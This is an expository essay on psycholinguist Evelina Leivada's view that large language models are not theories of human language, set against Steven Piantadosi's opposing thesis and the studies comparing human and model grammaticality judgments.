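# Evelina Leivada's view that large language models are not theories of human language

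## What does Leivada claim, and what is she arguing against?

Evelina Leivada is a psycholinguist at the Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona and a research professor at ICREA, the Catalan Institution for Research and Advanced Studies. Since 2022, she and several co-authors have argued that large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, do not handle language as people do and do not explain how human language works. The cognitive scientist Steven Piantadosi argues instead that LLMs are theories of language and that their success refutes Noam Chomsky's theory, which has shaped linguistics since the 1950s. Other researchers argue more cautiously that LLMs have learned the form of language but not all the abilities people need to use it.

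Leivada mostly studies people. According to ICREA, she received her doctorate in Barcelona in 2015 and specialises in bilingual development and language variation. Since December 2025 she has directed her university's Center for Theoretical Linguistics. She draws on her research on people to test LLMs. Her staff page, Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona's *Evelina Leivada*, lists a study of why speakers prefer one order of adjectives to another and a study of how bilinguals notice agreement errors, and she has tested ChatGPT on both kinds of sentence.

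### How LLMs learn, and what generative linguistics holds

An LLM is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. During training, the network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a common fragment of one). The training software then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next token more probable, and repeats this on more text. The network has to estimate probabilities even for strings that nobody has ever written, so counting how often word sequences occur would not be enough. Mendívil-Giró (2026) points out in *Artificial Knowledge of Language* that with a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are more possible twenty-word sequences than particles in the universe. A mechanism called attention lets words far back in the text influence the prediction. Developers usually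 train the network further to answer users, often using human ratings, but they don't have to give it rules of grammar at any stage.

Generative linguistics, the programme that Chomsky began, studies a speaker's knowledge of language, which it regards as a system of mental rules that build sentences from phrases nested inside phrases. The standard illustration is how English speakers form questions. "The accordion that is being repaired is out in the rain" contains two instances of "is". To turn it into a question, speakers move the second one to the front ("Is the accordion that is being repaired out in the rain?"), although the first is nearer. Their rule picks out the verb of the main clause, so it depends on structure rather than word order. Generative linguists also argue that children hear too little evidence to work out such rules from nothing, and conclude that part of grammar is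 innate. This is known as the argument from the poverty of the stimulus.

Linguists also separate competence, what a speaker knows, from performance, what the speaker does with it on a given occasion. When someone says "The keys to the cabinet is on the table", nobody concludes that the speaker doesn't know how plurals work. The speaker has slipped because the singular "cabinet" stands next to the verb. Such slips are common. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, report that people produce the right verb in sentences of this type 85 percent of the time. Linguists therefore infer competence indirectly, largely from grammaticality judgments, which are speakers' answers when asked whether a sentence is well formed. The distinction makes a machine's test results hard to interpret, because a wrong answer could mean that the rule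 is missing or only that something interfered with it.

### Piantadosi's thesis

Chomsky judged deep learning to be useful, like a bulldozer, but said it teaches us nothing about human language. Piantadosi's *Modern language models refute Chomsky’s approach to language* (2024), a chapter that first circulated in 2023, argues nearly the opposite.

He means the word "theory" literally. Suppose a physicist does not know whether gravity weakens with distance or with the square of distance. The physicist can write one equation that contains both candidates,

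F(r, α) = α · (1/r) + (1 − α) · (1/r²),

and look for the value of α that best fits the measurements. If α comes out near 1, the first law is right; if it comes out near 0, the second is. Adjusting a parameter and choosing between theories are here the same act. Training an LLM, Piantadosi argues, is this procedure on a vast scale. The parameters span an enormous space of possible theories of how text continues, and training finds the one under which the actual text is most probable. The result is exact enough to run on a computer, and researchers can test its predictions against reading behaviour and brain recordings.

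Piantadosi acknowledges a gap in the analogy. The physicist wrote down both candidates and can get the answer from the value of α. An LLM has billions of parameters and nobody wrote down the candidates, so finding out what the trained network has learned is a research programme in itself. For Piantadosi, it is enough that "the theory is certainly in there". Leivada disagrees with him most sharply about whether a theory that no one can yet read explains anything.

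Piantadosi's case against innate grammar is stronger, because a single counterexample would refute the claim that no learner could acquire a language without inborn grammatical constraints. LLMs have biases, as every learning system does, but their designers built in none of the constraints that generative linguists had thought necessary. Piantadosi admits that the models train on at least a few thousand times as much language as a child receives. He answers that most of this text seems to teach knowledge of the world, and that 10 to 100 million words are enough for most syntactic features. He expects learning from even smaller amounts to succeed.

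Even so, showing that a machine can learn language without innate grammar does not show that children do. In a commentary published with Futrell and Mahowald's article, Annika McDermott-Hinman and Roman Feiman discuss the deaf children at a Nicaraguan school who created a sign language. Each new cohort added structure that was absent from the signing they had seen. McDermott-Hinman and Feiman say that LLMs learn only to reproduce the statistics of their training data. If the two critics are right, the success of LLMs refutes one argument for innate grammar but leaves open whether grammar is innate.

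Piantadosi's next argument is that the models compute by degrees. In most generative grammars a rule either applies or doesn't, whereas in an LLM many influences each push the probability of the next word up or down. This also makes training practical, because calculus can determine which way to move every parameter to reduce the error fastest. He argues that nothing is lost, since a continuous system can still end up with all-or-nothing behaviour, just as α may settle at almost exactly 0. From the success of such systems he infers that a good deal of human language also rests on graded computation. I think this inference is weaker than the one about innateness, as is any inference from what works in an engineered system to what happens in a brain.

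The last ground, learned structure, is the easiest to test. Researchers take a minimal pair, two sentences that differ in one detail, such as "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" and the same sentence with "is", and see which one the model gives the higher probability. The sentences have to match closely because a string's probability depends on much besides grammar. Futrell and Mahowald give the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, which assigns the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹ and the grammatical "The ancient crustaceans expired" about 2⁻⁵⁵, some 64 times less, because its words are rarer. Piantadosi reports that a variant of GPT-2 scored nearly 90 percent on SyntaxGym, a collection of controlled tests. He also cites work in which the internal states of trained models resemble the tree diagrams that linguists draw, and ChatGPT got his accordion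 question right. Futrell and Mahowald accept most of this evidence but warn that a model can be right for the wrong reasons, since a program that only counts short word sequences does fairly well on parts of one popular set of minimal pairs.

### A milder claim: form without use

One can reject Piantadosi's conclusion about Chomsky and still think that LLMs have learned a great deal of grammar. Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues, in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2024), divide linguistic ability in two. Formal competence is getting the form right, which includes knowing that "blick" could be an English word and "bnick" could not, and that "a days" is wrong although "a beautiful 5 days in New York" is fine. Functional competence is using language to get things done, which takes reasoning, knowledge of the world and a sense of what other people have in mind. The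 division comes from neuroscience. People with global aphasia, who have lost nearly all their language, can still play chess and do arithmetic, and the brain areas that respond to sentences do not respond to sums. They conclude that LLMs' formal competence in English is near the human level, while their functional competence is patchy.

They say they are not using "competence" in Chomsky's sense, in which it contrasts with performance. They consider that contrast hard to draw in both people and models.

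The division between language and thought matters for Leivada because it would disqualify some of her evidence. Mahowald and colleagues call it a fallacy to conclude that a model is bad at language because it is bad at thinking. Leivada, Dentella and Murphy (2023), in *The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models*, criticize ChatGPT for naming the Russian cosmonaut Valentina Tereshkova when asked for famous women from Italy. Under the division, that error is a gap in world knowledge and has no bearing on grammar. Leivada and her co-authors reply that the division needs more justification, and that a separation observed after brain damage does not show that language and thought develop separately in healthy people.

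### Leivada's position

Leivada's case against both views contains three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

LLMs do not judge grammar as people do. Speakers accurately judge which sentences belong to their language, and they give the same answer when asked again. In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) found that three OpenAI models of the time were less accurate and less consistent than people. The task was metalinguistic, meaning that it asked for a statement about language, and a system might conceivably do badly at it and still write faultless English.

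Leivada claims that LLMs do not compose and understand meanings as people do. Compositionality is the principle that a sentence's meaning follows from its parts and how they combine, which is why "Mary deceived Lucy" and "Lucy deceived Mary" differ in meaning despite using the same words. In UABDivulga's *Your favorite virtual assistant responds to you* (2025), a public statement that she signed, Leivada describes a comparison of 400 people with seven models on very simple questions about such sentences. The models did worse overall and made some errors that no person made. In *Fundamental Principles of Linguistic Structure Are Not Represented by ChatGPT*, Murphy, Leivada and colleagues (2025) make the same criticism of o3-mini-high, an OpenAI model that works through intermediate steps before it answers.

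Leivada also claims that LLMs do not explain human language. Unlike her other two claims, this one does not rest on test results, which go out of date. When *The Quo Vadis* reappeared in 2026 in the volume that Mendívil-Giró edited, a figure caption noted that newer versions of ChatGPT pass an agreement test that ChatGPT failed in 2023, and referred readers to harder tests. A model that equalled people on every test might still explain nothing about them, just as a pocket calculator gives correct sums without showing how people add in their heads.

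Leivada acknowledges in the UABDivulga statement that LLMs are among the most impressive advances of recent years and that people use them successfully for autocompletion and for answering questions. Leivada and colleagues also accept that the models' sentences largely follow the rules of the target language; their complaint is about the kind of errors the models still make. Murphy and colleagues agree in principle with an idea also found in Piantadosi's chapter, that a clever enough learner might recover parts of syntax and thought from text alone, but they want to see it demonstrated.

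### Who signed what

Leivada has written most of this work with co-authors, who vary from paper to paper. They include Elliot Murphy, a neuroscientist and linguist in Houston, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning. Vittoria Dentella, a researcher at the University of Pavia, and Fritz Günther, a psychologist in Berlin, worked with her on most of the experiments that compare models with human participants.

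| Year | Paper | Leivada's co-authors |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | *A model for learning strings is not a model of language* | Murphy |
| 2023 | *DALL·E 2 fails to reliably capture common syntactic processes* (on an image generator) | Murphy, Marcus |
| 2023 | *Systematic testing of three Language Models* | Dentella, Günther |
| 2023 | *The Quo Vadis* (in a book, 2026) | Dentella, Murphy |
| 2024 | *Evaluating the language abilities of humans vs. Large Language Models* | Dentella, Günther |
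| 2024 | *Reply to Hu et al.* | Günther, Dentella |
| 2024 | *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks* | Dentella, Günther, Murphy, Marcus |
| 2025 | *Language learning in vivo vs. in silico* | Dentella, Günther |
| 2025 | *Fundamental Principles of Linguistic Structure* | Murphy, Dentella, Montero, Günther, Marcus |

Neither Murphy nor Marcus co-authored the 2023 study of grammaticality judgments or the reply to its critics. In her public statement, Leivada warns that AI systems are indifferent to the truth of their words, a remark she attributes to a book by Marcus. She is an associate editor of *Biolinguistics*, which published *Evaluating the language abilities* and *Fundamental Principles*, though a different editor handled the latter.

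In *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025), Leivada and her co-authors concede that linguists still have no solid theory of what is impossible in human grammar. Her 2026 publications include *A sentence is worth a thousand pictures*, with Marcus, Günther and Murphy, and *Machine yearning*, a commentary on Futrell and Mahowald written with Murphy, Paolo Morosi and Andrew Nevins. With Nikoleta Pantelidou, Raquel Montero and Morosi, she also reports that the size of a language's community predicts LLMs' accuracy on a test with invented words better than its grammatical complexity does.

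These papers vary in how strongly they deny that LLMs explain language. The 2022 title denies it without qualification. A year later Dentella and colleagues wrote that adopting the models as theories of human language "is not motivated at their current stage of development", which leaves room for better models. Leivada left much less room in her statement of January 2025, where she attributed the flaws to language modelling as a method and said that intelligence, reasoning and the link between words and the world cannot emerge as a by-product of statistical inference. Newer models could refute the cautious claim by passing the tests, but whether the stronger claim holds depends on what a theory of language must do.

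## Why does she say a language model cannot be a theory of language?

In *The Quo Vadis*, Leivada, Dentella and Murphy adopt the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij's view that a scientific model has four elements: an object (the thing under study), a medium (what represents it), a meaning (the content of the representation) and a user, who hopes to learn from it. In an orrery, a clockwork model of the solar system, the object is the planets, the medium is a set of brass gears, the meaning is where each planet will stand on a given date, and the user may be an astronomer or a child.

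Someone using a geared model of the planets learns about them only by translating facts about the gears into facts about the sky. This requires that some parts of the model correspond to parts of the world, and that other people can inspect, rebuild and change the model. Leivada and her co-authors argue that LLMs meet neither condition, so a discovery about an LLM can't be translated into a discovery about human language. They limit this conclusion to LLMs "at their current stage of development".

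### Object, medium and meaning

An LLM is supposed to model human language, but the authors argue that its output differs from human language in kind. In their example from 2023, ChatGPT approved a sentence with an agreement error and explained that the verb "was" is in the past tense and agrees with the subject "sounds". They argue that a person might carelessly overlook the error but would never defend it that way.

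A mismatch of this sort makes a model inaccurate, but every model is inaccurate in some way. Piantadosi quotes the statistician George Box's remark that all models are wrong and some are useful. The authors must therefore also claim that the errors are so alien that nobody can tell which findings apply to people. One chatbot's explanation of its own answer is weak evidence for that.

Leivada and her co-authors also object to the secrecy around commercial models. OpenAI did not disclose what text it trained GPT-4 on, and outsiders could not tell in what form its models stored what they had learned. ChatGPT gave 2021 as the end of its training data, yet it named Elon Musk as head of Twitter, a post he took in 2022. They call commercial confidentiality a major obstacle to describing what LLMs do as linguistic theory. That obstacle exists only with commercial products. In *You Can't Fight in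 Here! This is BBS!*, their reply to the commentaries on their article, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) cite Pythia and OLMo, two model families whose makers publish the whole training process. Linguists also train small models themselves, using about 36 cents' worth of electricity for each. But open models don't solve the harder problem of finding out how a model stores what it has learned. A researcher who has all the code and training texts still doesn't know how the trained network represents a relative clause.

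As for meaning, the authors want a model of language to distinguish sharply between possible and impossible sentences. They gave ChatGPT two sentences of "Shmenglish". One is wrong in Standard English but fine in Belfast English. The other breaks a principle that Chomsky proposed for all languages, under which each noun phrase that a verb requires has exactly one role, such as doer or receiver. ChatGPT failed to distinguish the sentence that was merely foreign from the one that was impossible. This too was a single exchange, and the authors note that nobody had yet run the large, systematic test the claim requires.

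### Questions before tools

Leivada and her co-authors hold that researchers should start with a hypothesis about a specific problem and only then look for a tool. If someone finds that word frequency affects how well an LLM handles agreement between distant words, that finding itself needs to be explained. They have in mind the five questions Chomsky set for linguistics: what knowledge of language is, how people acquire it, how they use it, how the brain implements it, and how it emerged in the species. Chomsky allows that AI might be a good tool for finding unnoticed patterns in large amounts of data, but such patterns don't answer any of these questions.

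The authors accept that other linguists may ask other questions, and that new technology can prompt new hypotheses. So whether the question comes before the technology matters less than having a question at all, and some work on LLMs has one. Piantadosi asks whether a learner could discover hierarchical structure that nobody built in, and whether predicting words could give it enough of a signal to acquire most of grammar. Both bear directly on Chomsky's second question, whether or not Piantadosi's answers are right.

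*The Quo Vadis* also contains a challenge based on work by Csaba Veres. LLMs learn the programming language Python as well as they learn natural languages, yet nobody concludes that they are unveiling the secrets of Python. The comparison shows that success at learning a language need not come from anything peculiar to human language. But Python's grammar has no secrets to unveil, because its designers wrote it down, whereas nobody has a complete grammar of English. Python also has a phrase structure grammar, with expressions nested inside expressions, so a network that learns it from text has had to handle nesting. That gives some support to the view that LLMs can be theories of language.

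Leivada and her co-authors give a condition under which they would change their minds. If an LLM predicted that people would find sentence type A harder to parse than type B, no existing theory gave a reason to expect this, and experiments then showed it to be true, LLMs would become more relevant to linguistic theory. In 2023 the authors knew of no such case. The nearest thing in Futrell and Mahowald's reply is their claim that neural networks have learning biases matching real properties of language that linguists had not known or not emphasised. One is information locality, roughly the tendency of words that help predict each other to stand close together. This finding is about how languages are structured rather than parsing difficulty, so it doesn't meet the condition as written, though it is the same kind of contribution.

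An LLM could meet this condition without explaining language. Elsewhere in the paper, Leivada and colleagues deny that predicting people's behaviour or brain responses gives a model explanatory power, so by their standards the LLM could still be no more than a good source of hypotheses.

### A system that can fit anything

A later objection applies regardless of how any model performs. Networks of the kind used in LLMs are universal function approximators, which means that with enough parameters they can be set to imitate almost any relation between inputs and outputs as closely as one likes. Murphy and colleagues therefore class LLMs with mathematical tools such as Fourier series, which build complicated curves by adding up simple waves. They quote J. Collins, who objects that an LLM's capacity to represent things is "unbounded", which makes any particular representation arbitrary. Collins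 does not object to models that are probabilistic, tuned to data or hard to understand, since mature sciences use such models too.

Futrell and Mahowald, who reject the objection, explain it with epicycles. Ptolemy put the Earth at the centre of the universe and had each planet ride on a small circle whose centre travelled round a larger one. In modern notation, a point in the plane is a complex number z, steady motion round a circle of radius r is r·e^(ikt), where k gives the speed and direction of turning, and stacking circles means adding terms:

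z(t) = r₁·e^(ik₁t) + r₂·e^(ik₂t) + r₃·e^(ik₃t) + …

This is a Fourier series, and with enough terms it will trace any closed path. Imagine a planet that moved in a square. An astronomer could start with a circle of radius 1, add one of radius 1/9 that turns three times as fast in the opposite direction, then one of radius 1/25 that turns five times as fast in the original direction:

z(t) = e^(it) + (1/9)·e^(−3it) + (1/25)·e^(5it) + …

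Epicycles can approximate even a square orbit, which no planet has. The corners of a square are about 1.41 times as far from its centre as the midpoints of its sides. One circle gives a ratio of 1, two give 1.25, three give 1.36, and adding more brings the ratio as close to 1.41 as desired. Since epicycles could fit square orbits too, astronomers could learn nothing from their accuracy with real orbits about why planets move as they do. Under Newton's law of gravitation, a planet cannot circle the sun in a square, so a single planet that did would be evidence against the law. Chomsky made the same point in a letter to Marcus, joking about a physicist whose great two-word theory, "Anything goes," accounts for everything.

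Piantadosi has two answers. First, a trained model is no longer "anything goes", because its parameters have definite values and it carries out one specific computation, which can turn out to be wrong. Second, learners that are equally powerful in principle perform very differently in practice. A simple three-layer network can approximate any computable function but would predict text poorly, and an earlier design, the LSTM, did less well than current ones. The square orbit illustrates his point, since a circular path takes one term and a square takes infinitely many. The number of terms needed is therefore informative even when any path can be fitted.

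This reply refutes the simple form of the argument. It also changes the question from whether LLMs can learn human language to whether the same things are easy for LLMs and for people.

### What LLMs find easy to learn

In replies to Piantadosi, Roni Katzir and, separately, Jordan Kodner, Sarah Payne and Jeffrey Heinz stress that children learn from far less language than LLMs do. On this view, LLMs fail as theories because they learn so differently from us. Leivada and colleagues cite, among other evidence, an experiment in which Yedetore and colleagues trained networks on speech from a corpus of conversations with children. The networks captured the surface statistics of the speech well, but they formed yes/no questions more as if they had learned a rule about word order than the correct rule about structure.

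Kodner's group argues that such flexible learners need unfeasible amounts of data. Besides his point that most of the extra text does not teach syntax, Piantadosi answers that a single bit of information can halve the number of likely hypotheses. He and Yang had built a learner that found key computations for grammar from tiny amounts of data. That learner was not an LLM, so it shows that a flexible learner can succeed with little data, but not that LLMs do.

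Experiments with impossible languages address the question more directly. Such a language might place a marker a fixed number of words after the verb, regardless of sentence structure, which no known human language does. Julie Kallini and colleagues, including Futrell and Mahowald, published the best-known test in 2024. They rewrote an English corpus using unnatural rules, including shuffling words, reversing their order and placing markers by counting words, and trained GPT-2 models from scratch on each version. According to Futrell and Mahowald, every impossible version was harder to learn than English. In a 2026 commentary, Bowers and Mitchell interpreted the study as finding that only two were harder, which Futrell and Mahowald call a mischaracterisation.

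*Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025), by Imry Ziv, Katzir and others, applied the same method to more languages and more kinds of distortion. In most cases, GPT-2 learned the real language and its impossible counterpart equally easily. Its learning curves also did not separate the real languages as a group from the impossible ones.

The second study is more relevant to Leivada's argument. Every learner finds some patterns easier than others, so a gap between English and distorted English shows that GPT-2 has learning biases, but not that they are human ones. Showing that would require the gap to appear across languages, and in the wider sample it mostly didn't. Both studies used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, so their results may not hold for every network of its kind.

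The evidence about humans is no firmer. Futrell and Mahowald cite an experiment by Musso and colleagues (2003) in which people learned an impossible variant of Italian about as quickly and accurately as the real language. Piantadosi adds that nobody knows what the space of possible languages is, and Leivada and her co-authors concede much the same in their 2025 study of sentence probabilities. In their 2026 commentary, Kallini and Christopher Potts propose replacing the pass-or-fail test with the question of what the pattern of successes and failures reveals about the biases that help a learner acquire language. That seems a better use of such experiments, and it would also provide the definite research question that *The Quo Vadis* calls for.

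### Can a theory that nobody can read explain anything?

Even an LLM that learned exactly as children do might leave everyone in the dark about how it managed. Piantadosi illustrates the difficulty by rewriting his gravity equation as

F(r, α) = (α·(r − 1) + 1) / log((eʳ)ʳ).

The denominator is just r² written in another form, so the equation is the same as before, but a reader has to do some algebra to see which value of α corresponds to which law. Piantadosi admits that, in the same way, nobody knows how ChatGPT forms its questions. He claims only that it does so somehow, almost certainly not in Chomsky's way, and that its method works very well.

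When critics object that LLMs cannot explain why language is as it is, Piantadosi replies that Newton's laws don't explain why those laws hold and not others. He argues that all explanations end in assumptions, including Chomsky's. Chomsky traces human language to a single operation, "merge", which joins two elements into one, and he calls it minimal without comparing it with other simple operations. Piantadosi adds that some things in nature may never have a description simple enough for people to understand. There is probably no simple theory of why a share trades at a given price, for example, and the same might be true of language.

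The appeal to Newton is a good reply to anyone who demands that a theory explain even its own basic principles. It is a weaker defense of LLMs, because Newton's law is a statement that a student can read, apply to the tides and the moon, and see what would refute it. Nobody can yet extract from an LLM the law it is supposed to contain.

Müller (2025), in *Large Language Models*, bases his whole case on this difference between a theory, which consists of descriptive and explanatory statements about some part of reality, and a model, which is an abstract representation of that part. He imagines that engineers build a perfect replica of a human brain. It would judge sentences just as the person whose brain was copied does, and it would be "a masterpiece of engineering", but linguists would have to study it from the outside, as they already study people. Ben Ambridge and Liam Blything, who hold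 that the model is the theory, answer that every assumption is explicit in the computer code. Müller replies that the code describes how the network learns, and that nobody knows what the trained network is doing.

His argument is better than the one from ChatGPT's mistakes, because it concludes that even a machine that performed perfectly would not be a theory. Katzir and Danny Fox had argued that LLMs are not scientific theories partly because they lack the distinction between competence and performance. Müller objects that some respectable schools of grammar also reject that distinction, and that a theory with a false assumption is a bad theory but still a theory. By the same reasoning, the agreement errors in *The Quo Vadis* could show at most that an LLM is a wrong theory.

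Müller is himself critical of Chomsky. He writes that by 1974 psycholinguists had found it implausible that the mind uses Chomsky's transformations, which are rules that turn one sentence structure into another. He also writes that no convincing candidates for universals of syntax remain. In his view, linguists did not need LLMs to learn this, although the success of LLMs makes innate grammar look even less plausible. He credits Chomsky's theories for being definite enough for linguists to refute.

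### Learning from strings, and the disagreement that remains

Leivada and her co-authors describe LLMs as systems that stitch words together by probability, and insist that language is hierarchical and "not a linear system of strings". Futrell and Mahowald say much writing of this kind relies on a faulty inference, which they call the String Statistics Strawman. The inference is that LLMs do not model language because language is a system that generates sentences from structures, while LLMs are statistical models trained on strings of words, and Chomsky showed in 1957 that the statistics of strings do not capture grammar. Futrell and Mahowald argue that this conclusion doesn't follow, because a system trained on strings may come to represent more than strings, just as children learn from sound waves but can represent more than sounds.

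They support this with experiments. In 2018 McCoy and colleagues found that networks trained to turn statements into questions learned a rule based on word order. Ahuja and colleagues (2025) used the same data with a more realistic training objective, and their networks learned the structural rule. Other researchers have altered the internal states of LLMs and traced how the output changes, which is better evidence that a model uses a structure than a correct answer is.

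*The Quo Vadis* is only partly open to this criticism. It grants that a learner can infer hierarchical structure from examples alone, but argues that this would not be enough to connect forms with meanings. The title of Leivada and Murphy's 2022 paper, *A model for learning strings is not a model of language*, is more open to it.

Futrell and Mahowald agree with Leivada that "language models do not replace linguistic theories", and they write that linguistic theory contains the best available account of what speakers know. They compare a grammatical rule to a belief. People believe that the moon is not made of cheese even if they have never had the thought, and this belief helps to predict what they will say even if no single mechanism in the brain corresponds to it. A grammatical rule might be real in the same way, both in a person and in an LLM. The philosophers James Ladyman and Ryan Nefdt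 question whether such patterns belong to the language or to the mind, but they regard LLMs as good scientific models of some aspects of language, though not of the mechanisms behind it.

The remaining dispute is whether an LLM can be a scientific model or only a tool. One commentator, Philip Resnik, imagines aliens who learned to write by reading everything people have ever written, and asks why their brains should work like ours. Futrell and Mahowald answer with sharks and dolphins, which find their prey by different senses. A dolphin that studied hunting would still learn a lot from a shark, because it would find out which of its assumptions about hunting were unnecessary. That is a fair defence of LLMs as models of how language can be learned. But Leivada is studying human language, so for her purposes an LLM would have to show how language works in humans.

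## Do language models judge grammar as people do?

In a 2023 study, Dentella and colleagues compared LLMs with people by asking both to judge whether sentences were grammatical. They gave 80 English sentences to three OpenAI models and to 80 native speakers, and asked the same question about each sentence: "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?"

The sentences covered eight phenomena, such as agreement between a verb and a distant subject or the order of adverbs, with five grammatical and five ungrammatical examples of each. Each model judged every sentence ten times, in random order, for 800 answers per model. Each person judged the ten sentences for one phenomenon, also ten times each.

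One of the ungrammatical sentences, slightly shortened, is "The trophy that the athlete who the restaurant had hired was stolen later." It has three subjects (the trophy, the athlete and the restaurant) but only two verbs. "Had hired" goes with the restaurant and "was stolen" goes with the trophy, so the athlete has no verb. Adding "won" after "hired" fixes the sentence. The mistake is easy to miss because readers notice it only if they keep track of which subject still needs a verb.

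### A tendency to answer "yes"

Half of the sentences were grammatical, so random guessing would get 50 percent right. All three models did only slightly better.

| Model | Date of test | Overall accuracy | "Yes" answers | Accuracy on grammatical sentences | Accuracy on ungrammatical sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-002) | November 2022 | 59.0% | 60.0% | 69% | 49% |
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) | January 2023 | 55.6% | 89.1% | 95% | 17% |
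| ChatGPT | February 2023 | 57.0% | 75.0% | 82% | 32% |

On a test with equal numbers of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, accuracy is A + Y − 50 on the grammatical ones and A − Y + 50 on the ungrammatical ones, where A is the overall accuracy and Y is the percentage of "yes" answers. Text-davinci-003 got nearly all the grammatical sentences right, but it answered "yes" to nearly everything. People did about as well as the models on the grammatical sentences and far better on the ungrammatical ones.

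The models' answers also changed from one repetition to the next. On average, a model gave its less frequent answer to a sentence 1.84 times out of ten, where 5 would mean an even split. When text-davinci-002 judged an ungrammatical sentence, its previous answer did not predict its next one. Text-davinci-003 was the most consistent of the three, but any model that nearly always answers "yes" would be consistent. People became more accurate and more consistent with repetition, while the models did not generally improve.

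Chatbots' answers vary somewhat by design, because they usually pick each word partly at random from the likely candidates. Dentella and colleagues reply that chance should affect only how a model words its answer, not whether the answer is "yes" or "no". To check whether this variation explained the errors, they counted only each model's more frequent answer to each sentence. The bias toward "yes" then grew from 74.7 percent of answers to 85 percent. They concluded that the models had learned neither the relevant rules of grammar nor the meanings of words.

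### The reanalysis

In *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) objected that the question also tests a model's grasp of the term "grammatically correct". They wrote a partner for each sentence to form a minimal pair and compared the probabilities that the two GPT-3 models gave to the two sentences. The grammatical sentence was more probable in all or nearly all the pairs, except for sentences like the one about the trophy. People also did badly on those, answering correctly 47.1 percent of the time. The more surprising a sentence was relative to its partner, the less often people accepted it (the correlation was −0.74 for text-davinci-002 and −0.67 for text-davinci-003).

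Hu and colleagues also questioned the answer key. It marks "Gary still perhaps drives to work" as ungrammatical, but 43 percent of participants accepted sentences of this kind. Some of the other "ungrammatical" sentences use "themselves" for one person, and on these the participants split into a group who followed the key and a group who accepted everything. Dentella and colleagues had attributed human errors mainly to limited variation between speakers and to lapses such as tiredness or pressing the wrong key, but Hu and colleagues see real differences in what people find acceptable. Weissweiler, Mahowald and Goldberg (2025), in *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules*, object more broadly to tests of this type. They argue that speakers rely on flexible, context-dependent patterns, so a test that assumes fixed rules misdescribes what there is to learn.

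The procedure also differed, as people had to press one of two keys, whereas the models could answer freely. When Hu and colleagues repeated the test with the exact instructions that people had received, the bias towards "yes" vanished in every model except text-davinci-002. The two GPT-3 models still scored near chance. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which the first study had not included, did better than people even by the original answer key.

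Leivada and her co-authors found some strange replies in the raw answers. Asked to reply with C for correct or N for not correct, one model wrote "I will be meeting with John and Karen C", which Hu and colleagues had counted as correct. When Leivada's group counted such replies as wrong, people again did better than the two GPT-3 models, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 still outperformed the older models. The group suspects that the newer models may have seen the test sentences, which were online by then.

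### Does a larger model close the gap?

Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2024), in *Language in vivo vs. in silico*, returned to four phenomena on which the earlier models had done poorly. They tested Google's Bard and ChatGPT-4 in September 2023 and added ChatGPT-3.5's answers from that February, for 1,200 judgments in all. They compared these with the answers of the 80 people in the first study. ChatGPT-4, which they estimated to be about nine times the size of ChatGPT-3.5, was right 80.3 percent of the time, compared with 76.1 percent for people.

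ChatGPT-4 led because of the grammatical sentences, of which it got 93.5 percent right. That implies about 67 percent on the ungrammatical ones, where people did better. These scores mean that ChatGPT-4 answered "yes" about 63 percent of the time when 50 percent would have been correct, so it still had a yes-response bias, though a milder one. The authors report that the bias had gone, because ChatGPT-4 was above chance on ungrammatical sentences. ChatGPT-4 also changed its answer between repetitions 12.5 percent of the time, against 9.6 percent for people. When the authors counted only the more frequent answer to each sentence, they found no significant difference in accuracy between ChatGPT-4 and people.

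Size can't be the whole explanation, because Bard did about as well as the larger ChatGPT-3.5, and the three models also differed in their training. The authors add that Bard and ChatGPT-4 could have had access to the sentences online. GPT-4 is the newest commercial model in this exchange, apart from o3-mini-high, which Murphy and colleagues questioned about grammaticality in 2025. These scores come from models of 2022 and 2023, so they are a poor guide to the chatbots of late 2026.

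### What judgments and rankings can show

The two methods can give very different scores for the same model. A model that answers "yes" to every question about grammar scores 50 percent on a balanced test, but it may still score 100 percent on minimal pairs if it assigns the grammatical sentence the higher probability each time.

The 50 percent result shows that this model is too unreliable to use for checking grammar. The model may still have learned the difference between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, because a habit of agreeing with the user would produce the same answers. The 100 percent result shows that the model is sensitive to whatever separates the two sentences in each pair. That need not be grammaticality itself, and the result doesn't show that the model sorts sentences into good and bad.

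Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024), in *Reply to Hu et al*, argue that people can tell something is wrong with a sentence without comparing it to another. If probability reflected grammaticality, they argue, a cut-off should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The best cut-off they found in Hu and colleagues' data classified 60 percent of the sentences correctly for text-davinci-002 and 58 percent for text-davinci-003, close to the models' scores when answering questions. They later got between 55 and 61 percent with 13 open models.

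A model can give the grammatical sentence in every pair the higher probability even if no single probability cut-off separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences much better than chance. Suppose that in each of a hundred pairs the ungrammatical sentence is slightly less probable than its partner, but the pairs differ so much in vocabulary and subject that both sentences of each pair are less probable than both sentences of the pair before. The model ranks all hundred pairs correctly. But a single cut-off can fall between the two sentences of only one pair. In each of the other 99, both sentences land on the same side and one is misclassified, so the cut-off classifies at most 101 of the 200 sentences correctly.

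### Three caveats, and an objection to both sides

Leivada and her co-authors also set out three general caveats in 2024. They warn against unlicensed generalisation, which means judging a model's overall abilities from a single task. Success on one task does not prove that a model is competent, just as a stopped clock can show the right time. A model can also fail one task and still be competent. Leivada and her co-authors accept this, and say their claim in the 2023 study was only that certain models judged certain sentences less well than people do.

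However, the 2023 article went too far when it concluded that the models had not learned the rules. The model-size study overreached in the same way when it took ChatGPT-4's imperfect score as a sign that the model does not encode the structural generalisations behind grammatical sentences, even though people had scored lower overall.

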